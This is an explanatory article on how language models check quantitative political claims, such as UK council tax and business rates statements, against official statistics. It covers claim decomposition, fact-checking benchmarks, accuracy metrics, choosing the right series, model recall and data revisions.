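# Can language models reliably check quantitative political claims against official statistics?

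## What checking a political number against official statistics involves

Checking a political number means comparing a figure that a politician, party or government department has used in public with the figures that statistical bodies publish, and judging whether the published figures support the claim. This usually takes more than looking up one figure. Fact-checking charities, newspapers and statistics regulators do this work by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can also attempt it, and many people already use them for it.

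For example, on 25 March 2026 the UK's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) released the council tax levels that English councils had set for the coming year. Its press office wrote that day in *Council Tax Levels Publication* (2026) that the average Band D rise would be 4.9%, "the lowest level in three years".

Council tax is a yearly charge on homes. A home's value in 1991 puts it in one of eight bands, and each band pays a fixed share of the Band D amount, from six ninths in Band A to double in Band H, according to *Council Tax levels set by local authorities in England 2023 to 2024* from DLUHC (now MHCLG). MHCLG's *Council Tax levels set by local authorities in England 2026 to 2027* (2026) defines the Band D amount, the standard for comparison, as the tax on a Band D home where at least two adults have their main residence. The bill adds precepts to the council's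 own charge. These are sums for the county council (in London, the Greater London Authority), the police, the fire service, sometimes a combined authority, and the parish. The adult social care precept is instead an extra rise of up to 2% in the charge of the authority that runs social care, which keeps the money. Levies, which drainage boards, conservators and similar bodies charge to the council, are harder to spot. MHCLG's *CTR1*, the guidance for councils' returns, explains that the council counts them in its own charge. Claims such as the council tax "freeze" in Wandsworth, a London borough, depend on details like these.

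The sentence is true in percentage terms. The average Band D bill rose by 5.1% in 2023-24, 5.1% in 2024-25, 5.0% in 2025-26 and 4.9% in 2026-27. But the latest rise was £111, to £2,392, which is the largest cash rise in the fifteen years that MHCLG tabulates. The percentage also depends on the measure. The 4.9% includes parish precepts, and without them the rise is 4.8%. The average per dwelling, which counts each taxable home once instead of converting it to its Band D equivalent, rose by 5.5%. The total that councils plan to raise went up by 6.1%, partly because there are more homes to tax. "Three years" is also a convenient window, because the rise in 2022-23 was only 3.5%, and 4.9% is the fifth highest rise in the fifteen years. A checker who stops at the first matching percentage will correctly call the sentence literally true, but a householder probably wouldn't gather from it that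 the cash rise was the largest in fifteen years.

### Official statistics, and how a correct one can mislead

Official statistics are figures that a government or international statistical body publishes under stated definitions and methods. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics produces many of the best-known series, including employment and the public finances, but ministries also publish their own. For example, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) publishes council tax figures. Statistics Netherlands and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics are similar national bodies. The OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publish figures for many countries.

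A checker who goes to these sources can see how each figure was produced. The council tax average uses returns from all 296 billing authorities (the councils that send out the bills) and all 96 major precepting authorities in England, so it has no sampling error. Many other official figures come from surveys, and some of those have quality problems. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) describes continuing concerns about survey response and about population estimates for local areas. It also records more suspensions and cancellations over the past two years of accreditation, which marks statistics that meet the UK's code of practice. Even the council tax release contains corrections, because MHCLG revised its 2025-26 figures after Medway and North Kesteven councils supplied better data. A claim can therefore match the figure that was current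 when the speaker made it but differ slightly from the one online today.

An accurate figure can also be used to support a bad inference. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation has spent several years trying to define when this happens. Its current definition, in *A new definition*, is that a statistic misleads when someone uses it to make a descriptive statement that is accurate in itself but that the wider relevant evidence would not support. The regulator adds "significant public interest" as a condition, though it accepts that this is really a rule for when to step in. In its example, interest rates fall from March to April but stay above their level at the start of the year. "Interest rates reduced from March to April" is then correct, "interest rates are falling" could mislead, and "interest rates are at an all-time low" is wrong.

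Some claims are plainly wrong, while others can be judged only by asking what a listener would infer from them. In 2020 the Conservative Party claimed to have increased school funding by at least £5,150 per pupil. Funding had risen *to* £5,150, an increase of £150. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Misleadingness* treats this as a plain error, whatever anyone might infer from it. The claim by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in late 2023 that "debt is falling" was harder to check. The regulator had to ask whether "debt" included the Bank of England, whether it meant cash or a share of GDP, whether the period was a month, a year or a forecast, and whether the claim concerned debt overall or only the effect of government policy. An upward revision to GDP had lowered the debt ratio in the most recent months, but the ratio still stood at 97.8% in October 2023. Official forecasts showed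 it falling between 2024-25 and 2028-29. The regulator concluded that an ordinary listener would have taken Sunak to mean that debt was already falling, or that his policies had lowered it, and that neither was the case.

Earlier versions of the definition depended on what an audience was likely to believe, while the current one compares a statement with the evidence. The checker must still decide how an ordinary listener would understand the statement, which public debt figures can't show, so the current definition may suit a machine less well than it first appears.

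### The steps, in order

A full check has six steps, and a claim by another prime minister, Boris Johnson, illustrates each of them. On 24 November 2021 he told Parliament that more people were in work than before the Covid-19 pandemic. The figures come from *AI tools*, an article on how the UK regulator and the fact-checking charity Full Fact handled the case.

1. Split the claim into components. Johnson's sentence has a measure (people in work), a place he left unsaid (the UK), two dates (now, and just before the pandemic) and a comparison (more).
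2. Find the series that fits the measure. There were two candidates: employees on company payrolls, and everybody in paid work.
3. Choose the baseline and the dates. For payrolls these were February 2020 and October 2021. The wider series covers three-month periods, so the nearest match was December 2019 to February 2020 against July to September 2021, the latest figures then available.
4. Look for omissions. The payroll count leaves out the self-employed.
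5. Compute. Payroll employees rose from 29 million to 29.3 million. All people in paid work fell from around 33 million to 32.5 million.
6. Give a verdict. The head of the regulator wrote to Downing Street that the claim was incorrect.

An error in one step carries into the later ones. A checker can subtract one payroll figure from the other correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because of a mistake in step 2. In practice, checkers also return to earlier steps, for example to find another series after noticing that the payroll figures leave out the self-employed. Human fact-checkers have an advantage because they often ask the speaker for evidence, and in this case Johnson's office pointed to payrolls. A chatbot answering a reader's question about the same sentence usually has to guess which series the speaker had in mind.

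Rounding can make official figures look inconsistent. MHCLG gives average bills of £2,280 and £2,392, which differ by £112, but reports the rise as £111. A checker that treats every one-pound mismatch as an error will flag correct claims.

### Working from memory, with web search, or with data tools

A model that answers without looking anything up relies on patterns learned in training, so its answers can't reflect statistics released later. It may also mix up different versions of a revised figure.

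With web search, the model queries a search engine and answers from the text it retrieves. It can then reach this year's figures, though often through a news story or a press release. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that this process can lose a reference period, a revision footnote or a note on method, which are the details that steps 2 to 4 depend on. A model with a search tool also may not use it. *CIVI* (2026), a framework for testing models on civic information, therefore separates accuracy with search switched off from accuracy on the questions where the model could have searched but did not. If the second score is higher, the model tends to skip the search on questions it finds easy, which is sensible, but if it is lower, the model is skipping the search where it most needs one.

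With data tools, the model writes a database query or a short program, other software runs it on the published tables, and the number comes straight from the data. For large sources there is almost no alternative, because they hold more than any model can read as text. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) draws on 434 OECD tables with an average of 596,552 rows each, and the databases in *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) average 4.6 million records. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the IMF in which the model only translates a request into a query, and the official database returns the exact published figure.

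Exact retrieval helps because it guarantees that the number is a published one, but the query can still select the wrong number. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) presents a test developed with Statistics Netherlands. One question is about pupils at "small" Roman Catholic primary schools. To answer it, a model must find the right table among more than a thousand and then turn "small" into the code A041906, which stands for schools with fewer than 101 pupils. Definitions also differ between tables, so "green energy" includes biomass in one but not in another.

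A model's score under one of these ways of working is a poor guide to its score under the others. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on the same set of about 6,000 claims under several conditions, and compared their answers with the verdicts of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The models did badly from memory. Web search helped GPT-4o a great deal but made Gemini 2.0 Flash worse, so even results with search don't carry over from one model to another. The models did best when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, but each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so this result shows that a model can find and use an answer somebody has already worked out. Access to existing verdicts may also have improved the scores with search, since 46% of GPT-4o's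 checks with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. There is no reason to expect the same performance on a new claim when the model has only a statistical table to work from.

Results can also depend on how testers access a model. When Full Fact asked several chatbots about false online claims in 2026, it used the companies' developer channels. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them. These objections are self-interested but have some force, because a test of a bare model is weak evidence about a product that adds search and other tools. For the same reason, a good result on the website is weak evidence about the bare model that another company builds into its own checker.

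### What "reliably" could mean

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches a reference verdict. It flatters a lazy checker whenever one verdict is much more common than the rest. Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each class of verdict, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of the claims in that class that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

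F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, however rare a class may be. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true and 10 are false, and compare a checker that calls everything true with one that makes an effort:

| | Calls every claim true | Looks for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims it gets right | 90 of 90 | 78 of 90 |
| False claims it gets right | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
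| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| F1 for "true" | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| F1 for "false" | 0 | 0.53 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The first checker has higher accuracy but is useless because it has never caught a false claim. Of the 20 claims the second checker calls false, 12 are true, a problem that macro-F1 only partly reflects. That figure may matter most to anyone who publishes verdicts on named politicians.

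Either measure also depends on what counts as a match. In the Dutch test in November 2026, GPT 6 scored 0.10 on English questions when its query had to return exactly the right result, and 0.62 on a measure that Lageweg and colleagues designed to give credit for coming close. The strict score is usually the relevant one for a political claim, because a nearly right query can return the figure for the wrong year.

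Chatbots have some randomness built in, so the same question can produce different figures. The Market Research Society (MRS), a UK trade body, reported on a small trial of this in October 2025. Its testers asked several chatbots about UK GDP in 1973, according to Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*. MRS's *Inaccuracies of generative AI based search tools for extracting data* reports that all the answers looked plausible, few were right and none were repeatable. This was only one question, and an awkward one, because the correct figure depends on whether GDP is in 1973 prices or adjusted for inflation.

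The IMF team asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's own *World Economic Outlook*. *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes the results as 34% correct over ten tries in one conversation, 17% over ten tries in separate conversations, and 14% over five tries with the publication loaded. Five tries are too few to show that loading the source reduces accuracy. The gap between the first two figures is a reason for caution about repeated tries in one conversation, which are not independent because the model has its earlier answers in its context. Agreement between runs does not prove that an answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong series every time.

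The last quality is willingness to abstain when the evidence does not settle a claim. Many political claims call for this. For example, "Bills would have risen faster under the other party" is about a quantity, but no statistical release can confirm or refute it. Researchers score abstention in incompatible ways. Theologitis and colleagues treat "not enough info" as the correct answer for claims that a database cannot decide, including opinions and what-if statements. Such claims make up 45% of their full collection, so a model that always abstained would get 45% of it right. DeVerna and colleagues let models answer "Not Enough Information" but left that label out of macro-F1 because PolitiFact has no such verdict. A checker can also raise its accuracy by declining difficult claims, so accuracy on the claims it answers means little without the share of claims it answered.

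## Breaking a numerical claim into parts that can be checked

In the Budget speech of 26 November 2025, the Chancellor, the UK's finance minister, announced "lower tax rates for over 750,000 retail, hospitality and leisure properties" and called them "the lowest rates since 1991". The tax was business rates, which firms in England pay on their premises. Three MPs complained to the UK Statistics Authority, the regulator's parent body, that the claim was misleading. The authority's interim chair, Young (2026), answered them by breaking the claim into parts.

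A business rates bill depends mainly on two numbers. The rateable value is an official estimate of what a property would rent for in a year, and the multiplier is the tax rate, in pence per pound of rateable value. Before any reliefs:

bill = rateable value × multiplier

A lower multiplier doesn't guarantee a lower bill. Suppose a café's rateable value rises from £20,000 to £26,000 while the multiplier falls from 50p to 40p. The bill rises from £10,000 to £10,400, even though the tax rate has fallen by a fifth.

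### What a numerical claim can contain

Most numerical claims in politics combine some of the eight components below. A checker has a question to answer about each one, and all but the last also correspond to part of a database query.

| Component | In the business rates claim | Question for the checker | Place in a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | "tax rates", meaning the multiplier | Is this about the rate or the bill? | Column to read |
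| Unit | Unsaid: pence per pound of rateable value | Are all the figures in the same unit? | Unit of that column |
| Population | Over 750,000 retail, hospitality and leisure properties | Which properties get the new rates? | Filter on sector and size |
| Place | Unsaid: England | Does the figure cover the right area? | Filter on area |
| Period | Unsaid: 2026-27 | When do the new rates apply? | Filter on year |
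| Comparison | "lower" | Lower than in 2025-26? | Two years, one subtracted from the other |
| Ranking | "lowest since 1991" | Has any rate since 1991 been as low? | Minimum over all the years |
| Causal credit | Implied: the Budget lowered the rates | Would they have fallen anyway? | None |

The speaker left three of these unsaid, as is normal, so a checker has to supply them from context. A ranking needs far more data than a comparison, because "the lowest since 1991" involves every year from 1991 on, while "lower" involves only two. Causal credit doesn't belong in the query because, like the earlier claim about bills under another party, it depends on something no table records.

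A check can fail over a part of the claim as simple as its unit. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, Venktesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a true claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence gave that figure and another gave 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same sum. The model treated the two figures as contradictory and called the claim "conflicting".

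### Four ways to split a claim

One method is to give a model a few examples and have it write sub-questions about the new claim, usually ones with yes or no answers. The model sends each question to a search engine, and a checker then reads the claim, the questions and the evidence together. For the business rates claim, the questions might be whether all the new multipliers are below last year's, whether all are the lowest since 1991, and whether these businesses will pay less tax.

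The last of those isn't in the Chancellor's sentence, but many listeners would infer it. Questions can cover such implications better than the other methods can. Venktesh, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *QuanTemp*, give the example of a claim that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, spends four times as much to detain a person for a year as a public school spends on a student. The claim implies that people stay in detention for a year, so a good checker also asks how long they usually stay. But it is hard to know which implications to look for. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, point out that the best-known set of implied questions came from journalists' finished fact-checks, which don't exist for a new claim. Questions can also be about things that the claim doesn't depend on.

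In another method, the model rewrites the claim as a list of atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker compares each statement with evidence, and a fixed rule combines the results. This shows which statement failed, but it tends to lose the links between statements. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examined cases where a checker was right about the whole text but wrong after it was split. It found missing context (including lost causal and comparative links), vague references, needless fragments and changes of meaning. Two popular splitters had opposite weaknesses. FActScore produced too many fragments, some of them unclear on their own, such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations" from a passage about a fighter jet. VeriScore, which keeps only statements it classifies as verifiable, dropped that part of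 the passage.

Newer systems for splitting claims may make fewer errors. The developers of *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking veterinary answers, inspected 120 splits and found problems in 11, mostly minor, and no omissions. Five of the 11 slightly changed the meaning. Such changes may matter little in veterinary advice, but changing "fell to" to "fell by" would invalidate a check on a statistic.

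A third option is a semantic frame, a fixed form with named slots much like the rows of the table above. The model fills in each slot or marks it as empty. The dataset of claims about OECD tables mentioned earlier was built around such frames. Frames keep a comparison together with its baseline, and an empty slot shows the checker that the speaker left something out. But anything without a slot is lost, and a frame with a single population slot can't represent a sentence about two groups. *DecomposeRL* (2026) uses a looser version that prompts the model to list the parts and label each by type, for example quantitative, temporal, comparative or causal.

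The fourth method is to write a program. In the version that Venktesh and colleagues tested, called Program-FC, the model writes a series of steps such as "verify that discretionary spending rose by over 20%", and other software carries them out. Where official data are available, the program can be a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. With invented table names, a query for the business rates claim could look like this:

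```sql
SELECT SUM(properties)
FROM new_multipliers
WHERE sector = 'retail, hospitality and leisure'
  AND multiplier < (SELECT MIN(multiplier)
                    FROM old_multipliers
                    WHERE year BETWEEN 1991 AND 2025);
```

The query counts the properties whose new multiplier is below every earlier one since 1991. If the Chancellor's sentence is right as worded, the answer should be over 750,000. The query keeps the population and the ranking together, which a list of atomic facts often fails to do. It also exposes a choice left unstated in the Chancellor's sentence, because a multiplier created in 2026 has no history of its own and somebody must decide which older multipliers to compare it with. But the query does not measure bills, and it will return a precise number even if bills are what listeners care about.

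Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*, split the work of checking into steps instead of splitting the claim. They trained small models to match a claim's terms to a table's headings, extract the values and then calculate. Training on 350 examples raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from about 63% to 86% on claims about company accounts, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did equally well without the training when told to reason step by step. On an existing test of tables from computer science papers, the 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 58.5% to 59.2%, so the large gain may not carry over to tables from a statistics office.

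### True parts, misleading whole

Young confirmed that all the multipliers for retail, hospitality and leisure would fall between 2025-26 and 2026-27, and that one of them, the new multiplier for small businesses in these sectors, would be the lowest since 1991. The others would not fall that far. She understood the 750,000 to be the number of all retail, hospitality and leisure properties.

Now suppose a model splits the Chancellor's sentence into two atomic facts:

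- Over 750,000 retail, hospitality and leisure properties will get lower tax rates.
- The new tax rates include the lowest since 1991.

Both are true, but the sentence suggests that all 750,000 properties will get the lowest rates since 1991, which is false. A careful splitter would write the second item as "The rates for these 750,000 properties are the lowest since 1991", which a checker could then refute. The verdict depends on how the splitter interprets "the lowest rates", before anyone checks the figures.

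The verdict on a claim also depends on the rule for combining its parts. The small checking model presented in *MiniCheck* (2024) treats a claim as supported only if every part is. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes one rule that refutes a claim if any part is refuted, and another that takes the most common verdict among the parts. If two parts are true and one is false, the first rule gives "refuted" and the second gives "supported". A majority vote is a poor choice for political claims, because a speaker can surround one false number with several true ones.

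Hu and colleagues used a softer rule. Their checker gives each part a score between 0 and 1, and they take the harmonic mean:

combined score = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Here n is the number of parts and s₁ to sₙ are their scores. A claim passes if the result is above 0.5. If the lowest score were used instead, one mistake by the checker could make a true claim fail. But with this formula, a claim can pass even when the checker rates one part as probably unsupported. If two parts score 0.95 and a third scores 0.3, the combined score is 3 / (1.05 + 1.05 + 3.33), or 0.55, and the claim passes.

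None of these rules helps if the list of atomic facts omits the misleading part of the claim. A listener who hears "lower tax rates" may expect to pay less tax, but neither of the two atomic facts covers bills. Young judged that bills were likely to rise for many of these businesses because a revaluation taking effect in April 2026 would raise their rateable values, and the end of a relief would add to their bills. She concluded that ministers should have been clearer about whether they meant the multiplier or business rates as a whole.

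Adding "these businesses will pay less tax" to the list restores the comparison. But the prompt in *DecomposeRL* instructs the model to refute the whole claim if any part fails, so a checker that followed it would probably call the Chancellor's sentence false. Young did not go that far. She accepted that the multipliers were lower, praised a Treasury factsheet that explained why some bills would still rise, and said that ministers had missed opportunities to avoid misleading people. A checker needs to report separately on what the speaker said and what listeners may infer from it.

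### QuanTemp and its successor

QuanTemp was the first large collection of real numerical claims from fact-checkers. Venktesh and colleagues collected claims published by 45 fact-checking organisations and kept the 15,514 that were in English and contained at least two quantities. Software classified 47% of these as statistical, 27% as concerning dates or times, 15% as involving a range and 11% as comparing quantities. These labels are rough, since human reviewers agreed with 199 of the 250 they checked. The researchers reduced the organisations' many verdicts to three. About 58% of the claims are rated false, 19% true and 23% "conflicting", which covers partly true claims and ones with missing context. The Chancellor's sentence would probably be rated conflicting.

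For each claim, the researchers searched the web, removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites, and gave three snippets of evidence to RoBERTa-large, a small language model they had trained on about 10,000 of the claims. Without splitting the claims, its macro-F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 52.48. Splitting them with Program-FC raised this to 53.43, and splitting them into sub-questions raised it to 57.12. Sub-questions helped most with claims that compare quantities, raising the score from 40.72 to 53.59. The best result, 58.32, came from combining sub-questions with a model previously trained to answer questions about financial reports. GPT-4, given a few examples and no special training, scored only 36.50, but this was an early version of a model from 2023.

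One of their examples resembles the business rates case. The claim was that under a Republican tax plan "families making $86k" would see an average tax increase of $794. The evidence confirmed the $794, but only for 8 million households out of nearly 122 million in the lower three fifths by income. Program-FC produced a single step that repeated the claim, and the checker labelled the claim "conflicting". Given sub-questions about the amount and the families affected, the checker correctly labelled it "false". Splitting a claim too finely also caused errors. Program-FC divided a claim about the growth of US government spending, with and without stimulus money, into three statements, and the checker wrongly accepted the whole claim.

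These 2024 results probably overstate the benefit of splitting claims, because some of the evidence appeared online after the claims did, and a checker working at the time couldn't have seen it. In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, Venktesh, Prabhu and Anand (2025) gathered new evidence for the same claims, using only material that predated them. The unsplit claims scored 55.28, and three practical methods of splitting scored between 56.51 and 57.28. The gain shrank from more than four points to two at most, although the researchers also changed the search method, so the date restriction may not explain the whole drop.

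Another method reached 58.92 by drawing its search queries from the fact-checkers' explanations. New claims don't have these explanations, but the result suggests what better questions could achieve. The method also found 54% of the relevant evidence in its first ten results, compared with 32% for the unsplit claim and about 32% for the practical methods. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers used the same queries to decide which evidence was relevant.

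In the 2025 paper, a checker that saw no evidence and judged claims only by their wording scored a macro-F1 of 50.67. The best practical method scored less than seven points higher. Much of what looks like fact-checking on this test is therefore learned recognition of how false claims tend to be worded, which would be little help with a plainly worded statement from a finance minister.

### When splitting helps and when it hurts

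Trials with other checkers give mixed results. In the table, Hu and colleagues' scores are ordinary F1 for two verdicts, and the rest are macro-F1.

| Claims | Checker | Unsplit | Split | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.1 | 46.4 | Chungkham |
| QuanTemp | Llama 3.1 8B, one answer | 46.2 | 45.1 | Chungkham |
| QuanTemp | Llama 3.1 8B, best of ten answers | 53.2 | 51.8 | Chungkham and colleagues |
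| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 40.8 | 42.7 | Hu and colleagues |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 72.3 | 59.9 | Hu and colleagues |
| Longer chatbot answers | GPT-4o mini | 71.6 | 54.3 | Hu and colleagues |
| Rumours, with separate evidence and correct verdicts for each part | Qwen3-14B | 56.4 | 62.7 | Akhter and colleagues |
| Mixed claims, with the same evidence for every part | Qwen3-14B | 75.5 | 68.8 | Akhter and colleagues |

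Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Simpler statements are easier to judge, but every additional part brings another search and another chance of error. In simplified form:

accuracy without splitting = A(whole) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(part) × (1 − E)

A(whole) and A(part) are the checker's accuracy on the whole claim and on simpler parts. The term e is the chance that a single search returns misleading evidence, and E is the combined error from splitting the claim and from all the searches. If e is 5% and E is 15%, which are invented values, a weak checker that improves from 60% on whole claims to 80% on parts goes from 57% to 68% once these errors are included. A strong checker that improves only from 88% to 92% drops from about 84% to 78%. The researchers didn't measure e or E, so the formula can explain their results but not predict new ones. The rows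 for Hu and colleagues use FActScore, the finest of their three splitters, and the coarser ones lowered the stronger checkers' accuracy less.

They also varied the length of the text and the number of parts it was split into. With one-sentence inputs, the checker did best without splitting, at an F1 of 0.94, and fell to 0.85 with nine parts. With nine-sentence inputs, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then declined. They suggest using no more parts than there are sentences. That advice suits chatbot answers, where each sentence adds a fact or two, but a single sentence of a political claim can contain eight components.

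The evidence matters at least as much as the number of parts. Akhter and colleagues split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had people pick out the evidence for each. Splitting raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, by six points when the model received that evidence and the correct verdict on every part. The model scored 54.9 with the evidence but not the verdicts, slightly worse than without splitting. Its score fell to 43.4 when it relied on its own verdicts for the parts and saw all the evidence each time.

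The model's main weakness was finding false parts. It caught only 31% of them, and only 28% of the parts it called false were actually false. False parts were also rare, at 8% of all parts, while 20% of the claims were false. That works out to little more than one false part per false claim, so a checker that misses that part has little other evidence that the claim is false.

In a master's thesis by Chungkham (2025), *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*, sub-questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score for "conflicting" claims from 30.6 to 38.8 but cut its score for true claims from 41.2 to 31.7. Sub-questions helped with the claim that Donald Trump had "let federal contractors double offshoring jobs" in his first 18 months. When the model checked the claim as a whole, it found plenty of evidence of offshoring and answered "true". A separate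 question about the doubling led it to identify that nothing in the evidence showed a doubling.

Chungkham attributed 24 of the 40 errors on true claims to distraction by irrelevant sub-questions. For example, one true claim was that Senator Rand Paul's 2011 budget proposal included a large cut to the CDC, the US public health agency. But one sub-question was whether the agency's funding had fallen significantly. The model couldn't find out whether the cut had happened, and changed its answer from "true" to "conflicting". This is a serious fault when checking politicians, because it casts doubt on accurate statements. The benefit for "conflicting" claims is also unreliable. When Chungkham and colleagues had the same model write ten answers and a second model choose the best, sub-questions lowered the score for these claims from 40.3 to 35.2.

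One remedy is to split only the claims that need it. Chungkham trained a classifier to choose them, which gave a macro-F1 of 47.7, compared with 46.2 for never splitting and 45.1 for always splitting. Splitting exactly the "conflicting" claims would have given 52.9, but a checker would have to know which claims those were before checking them. Hu and colleagues had a model review its own list of parts for errors before the check. On political claims from PolitiFact, this raised the F1 score with FActScore's splitting method from 40.4 to 46.4.

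Other researchers adapt the splitter to the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) uses the checker's confidence to decide how finely to split a claim, because confidence and accuracy rose together in its tests. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter splitter that averaged a macro-F1 of 71.75 across six test settings and worked best with the checker it was trained alongside.

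All the checkers in these trials are small, old or both, and there are no comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026. If the trade-off holds, those models should gain less from splitting claims when they are given the evidence. *MiniCheck* found as early as 2024 that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. But a model checking claims against official statistics usually has to find the evidence first. Even a very strong model has to settle the measure, population, place and period before it can request the right series.

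## Finding the right official figures

The name of a measure rarely identifies a single series. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) lists twenty possible sources for G7 growth and inflation figures, including the OECD, the World Bank, two IMF databases, national statistical offices and commercial data firms. "Growth" could mean growth in gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up what an economy produces, or in gross domestic income, which adds up what people and firms earn by producing it. The two should be equal in theory but differ in practice because statisticians estimate them from different data. "Inflation" could mean the rise in consumer prices or in the prices of everything in GDP. A checker that picks a different series from the speaker's may mark a defensible figure as wrong.

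A single publisher's catalogue can be almost as confusing. Dutch municipalities sometimes merge, so Statistics Netherlands has separate regional tables for different years, and Lageweg and colleagues note that these can look nearly identical except for the year. Some of the office's tables have more than 1,200 columns. Definitions also change within a series. In 2023, for example, the office changed how it calculates electricity prices in its consumer price index, so a comparison across that year mixes two methods.

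The Dutch question about small Roman Catholic primary schools, mentioned earlier, shows how many choices a short question involves. It asks for the average number of students at these schools during 2003 and 2004. Once the model has found the right table, it must turn each phrase into a column, a code or a calculation:

| Words in the question | What the query needs |
|---|---|
| number of students | The column for enrolled pupils |
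| primary schools | Education type A025280 |
| Roman Catholic | Ideological basis A041917 |
| small | School size A041906 (fewer than 101 pupils) |
| 2003 and 2004 | Periods 2003SJ00 and 2004SJ00 |
| average | The mean over the two periods |

The answer is 13,755, which is the two-year average of the total number of pupils at schools with up to 100 pupils. The word "average" is ambiguous here, because many readers would expect it to mean pupils per school, which couldn't be more than 100. If the model used the neighbouring code A041907, which is for schools with 101 to 201 pupils, the query would still run with no sign of a mistake.

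### What models remember

The quickest way to get a figure is to ask a model without search or data tools, but how well this works depends heavily on the country. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions, mainly on population and health, about the UK, the US and Nigeria, and compared the answers with each country's official statistics. In English, the three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) got 66% to 79% right for the UK and the US but only 28% or 29% for Nigeria.

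The Nigerian result has a narrow base, because 81 of the 100 answers come from one survey report, but a wider test found something similar. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 26% of 5,358 statistical questions about the 54 African countries, compared with 96% of questions on culture and 98% on politics. A model that knows a country's politics well may still be little use for checking statistical claims about it. The researchers suspect that the format of the data is the cause. The Nigerian figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from running text.

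Language models also remember some measures much better than others. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 for consumer price inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. Unemployment and annual inflation change slowly, so a model that remembers only the general trend will usually be close. Quarterly growth varies more sharply, and the model missed many of those changes.

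Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, found a similar pattern in seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a quarter and asked whether the first published figure for US growth was above or below 2%. In comparisons between a strong quarter and a weak one from a different year, the models favoured the strong one 70% to 82% of the time. When both quarters were from the same year, this fell to 53% to 62%, with too few pairs to distinguish the result from guessing. The models seem to have learned which years were good or bad, which doesn't help much in checking a claim about a single quarter.

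Wrong answers from memory often look plausible. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* tested whether Qwen3-30B, a small 2025 model, could fill in the missing number in claims about OECD statistics. It gave the exact number in 2% of cases, but came within roughly a quarter of the true value in 15%. The researchers concluded that models had not memorised the facts in the paper's dataset, which is convincing for Qwen3-30B, but they didn't test a larger model. The IMF (2025) argued in its magazine that near misses are more dangerous than wild errors because they are harder to notice. This applies especially to fact-checking, since a remembered figure that is slightly off can make a correct claim look false.

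### First releases and revisions

Statistical offices often publish a first estimate from incomplete data, then revise it as more data arrive or their methods improve. Each dated version is called a data vintage. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) found that, among several US series, each payroll employment figure was revised an average of 12.9 times, compared with 10.3 for GDP, 5.0 for consumer prices and 1.9 for unemployment. Frequent revisions are not always large, and those to consumer price inflation were very small.

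A checker therefore needs to establish both whether the figure was right when the speaker used it and whether it is right now. For the US, a checker can answer the first question using the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's Real-Time Data Set or the St. Louis Federal Reserve's ALFRED database, which both keep dated earlier versions of the data. It would be unfair to call a minister's March claim wrong because of a revision published in June, but the minister would have less excuse for repeating the old figure in July.

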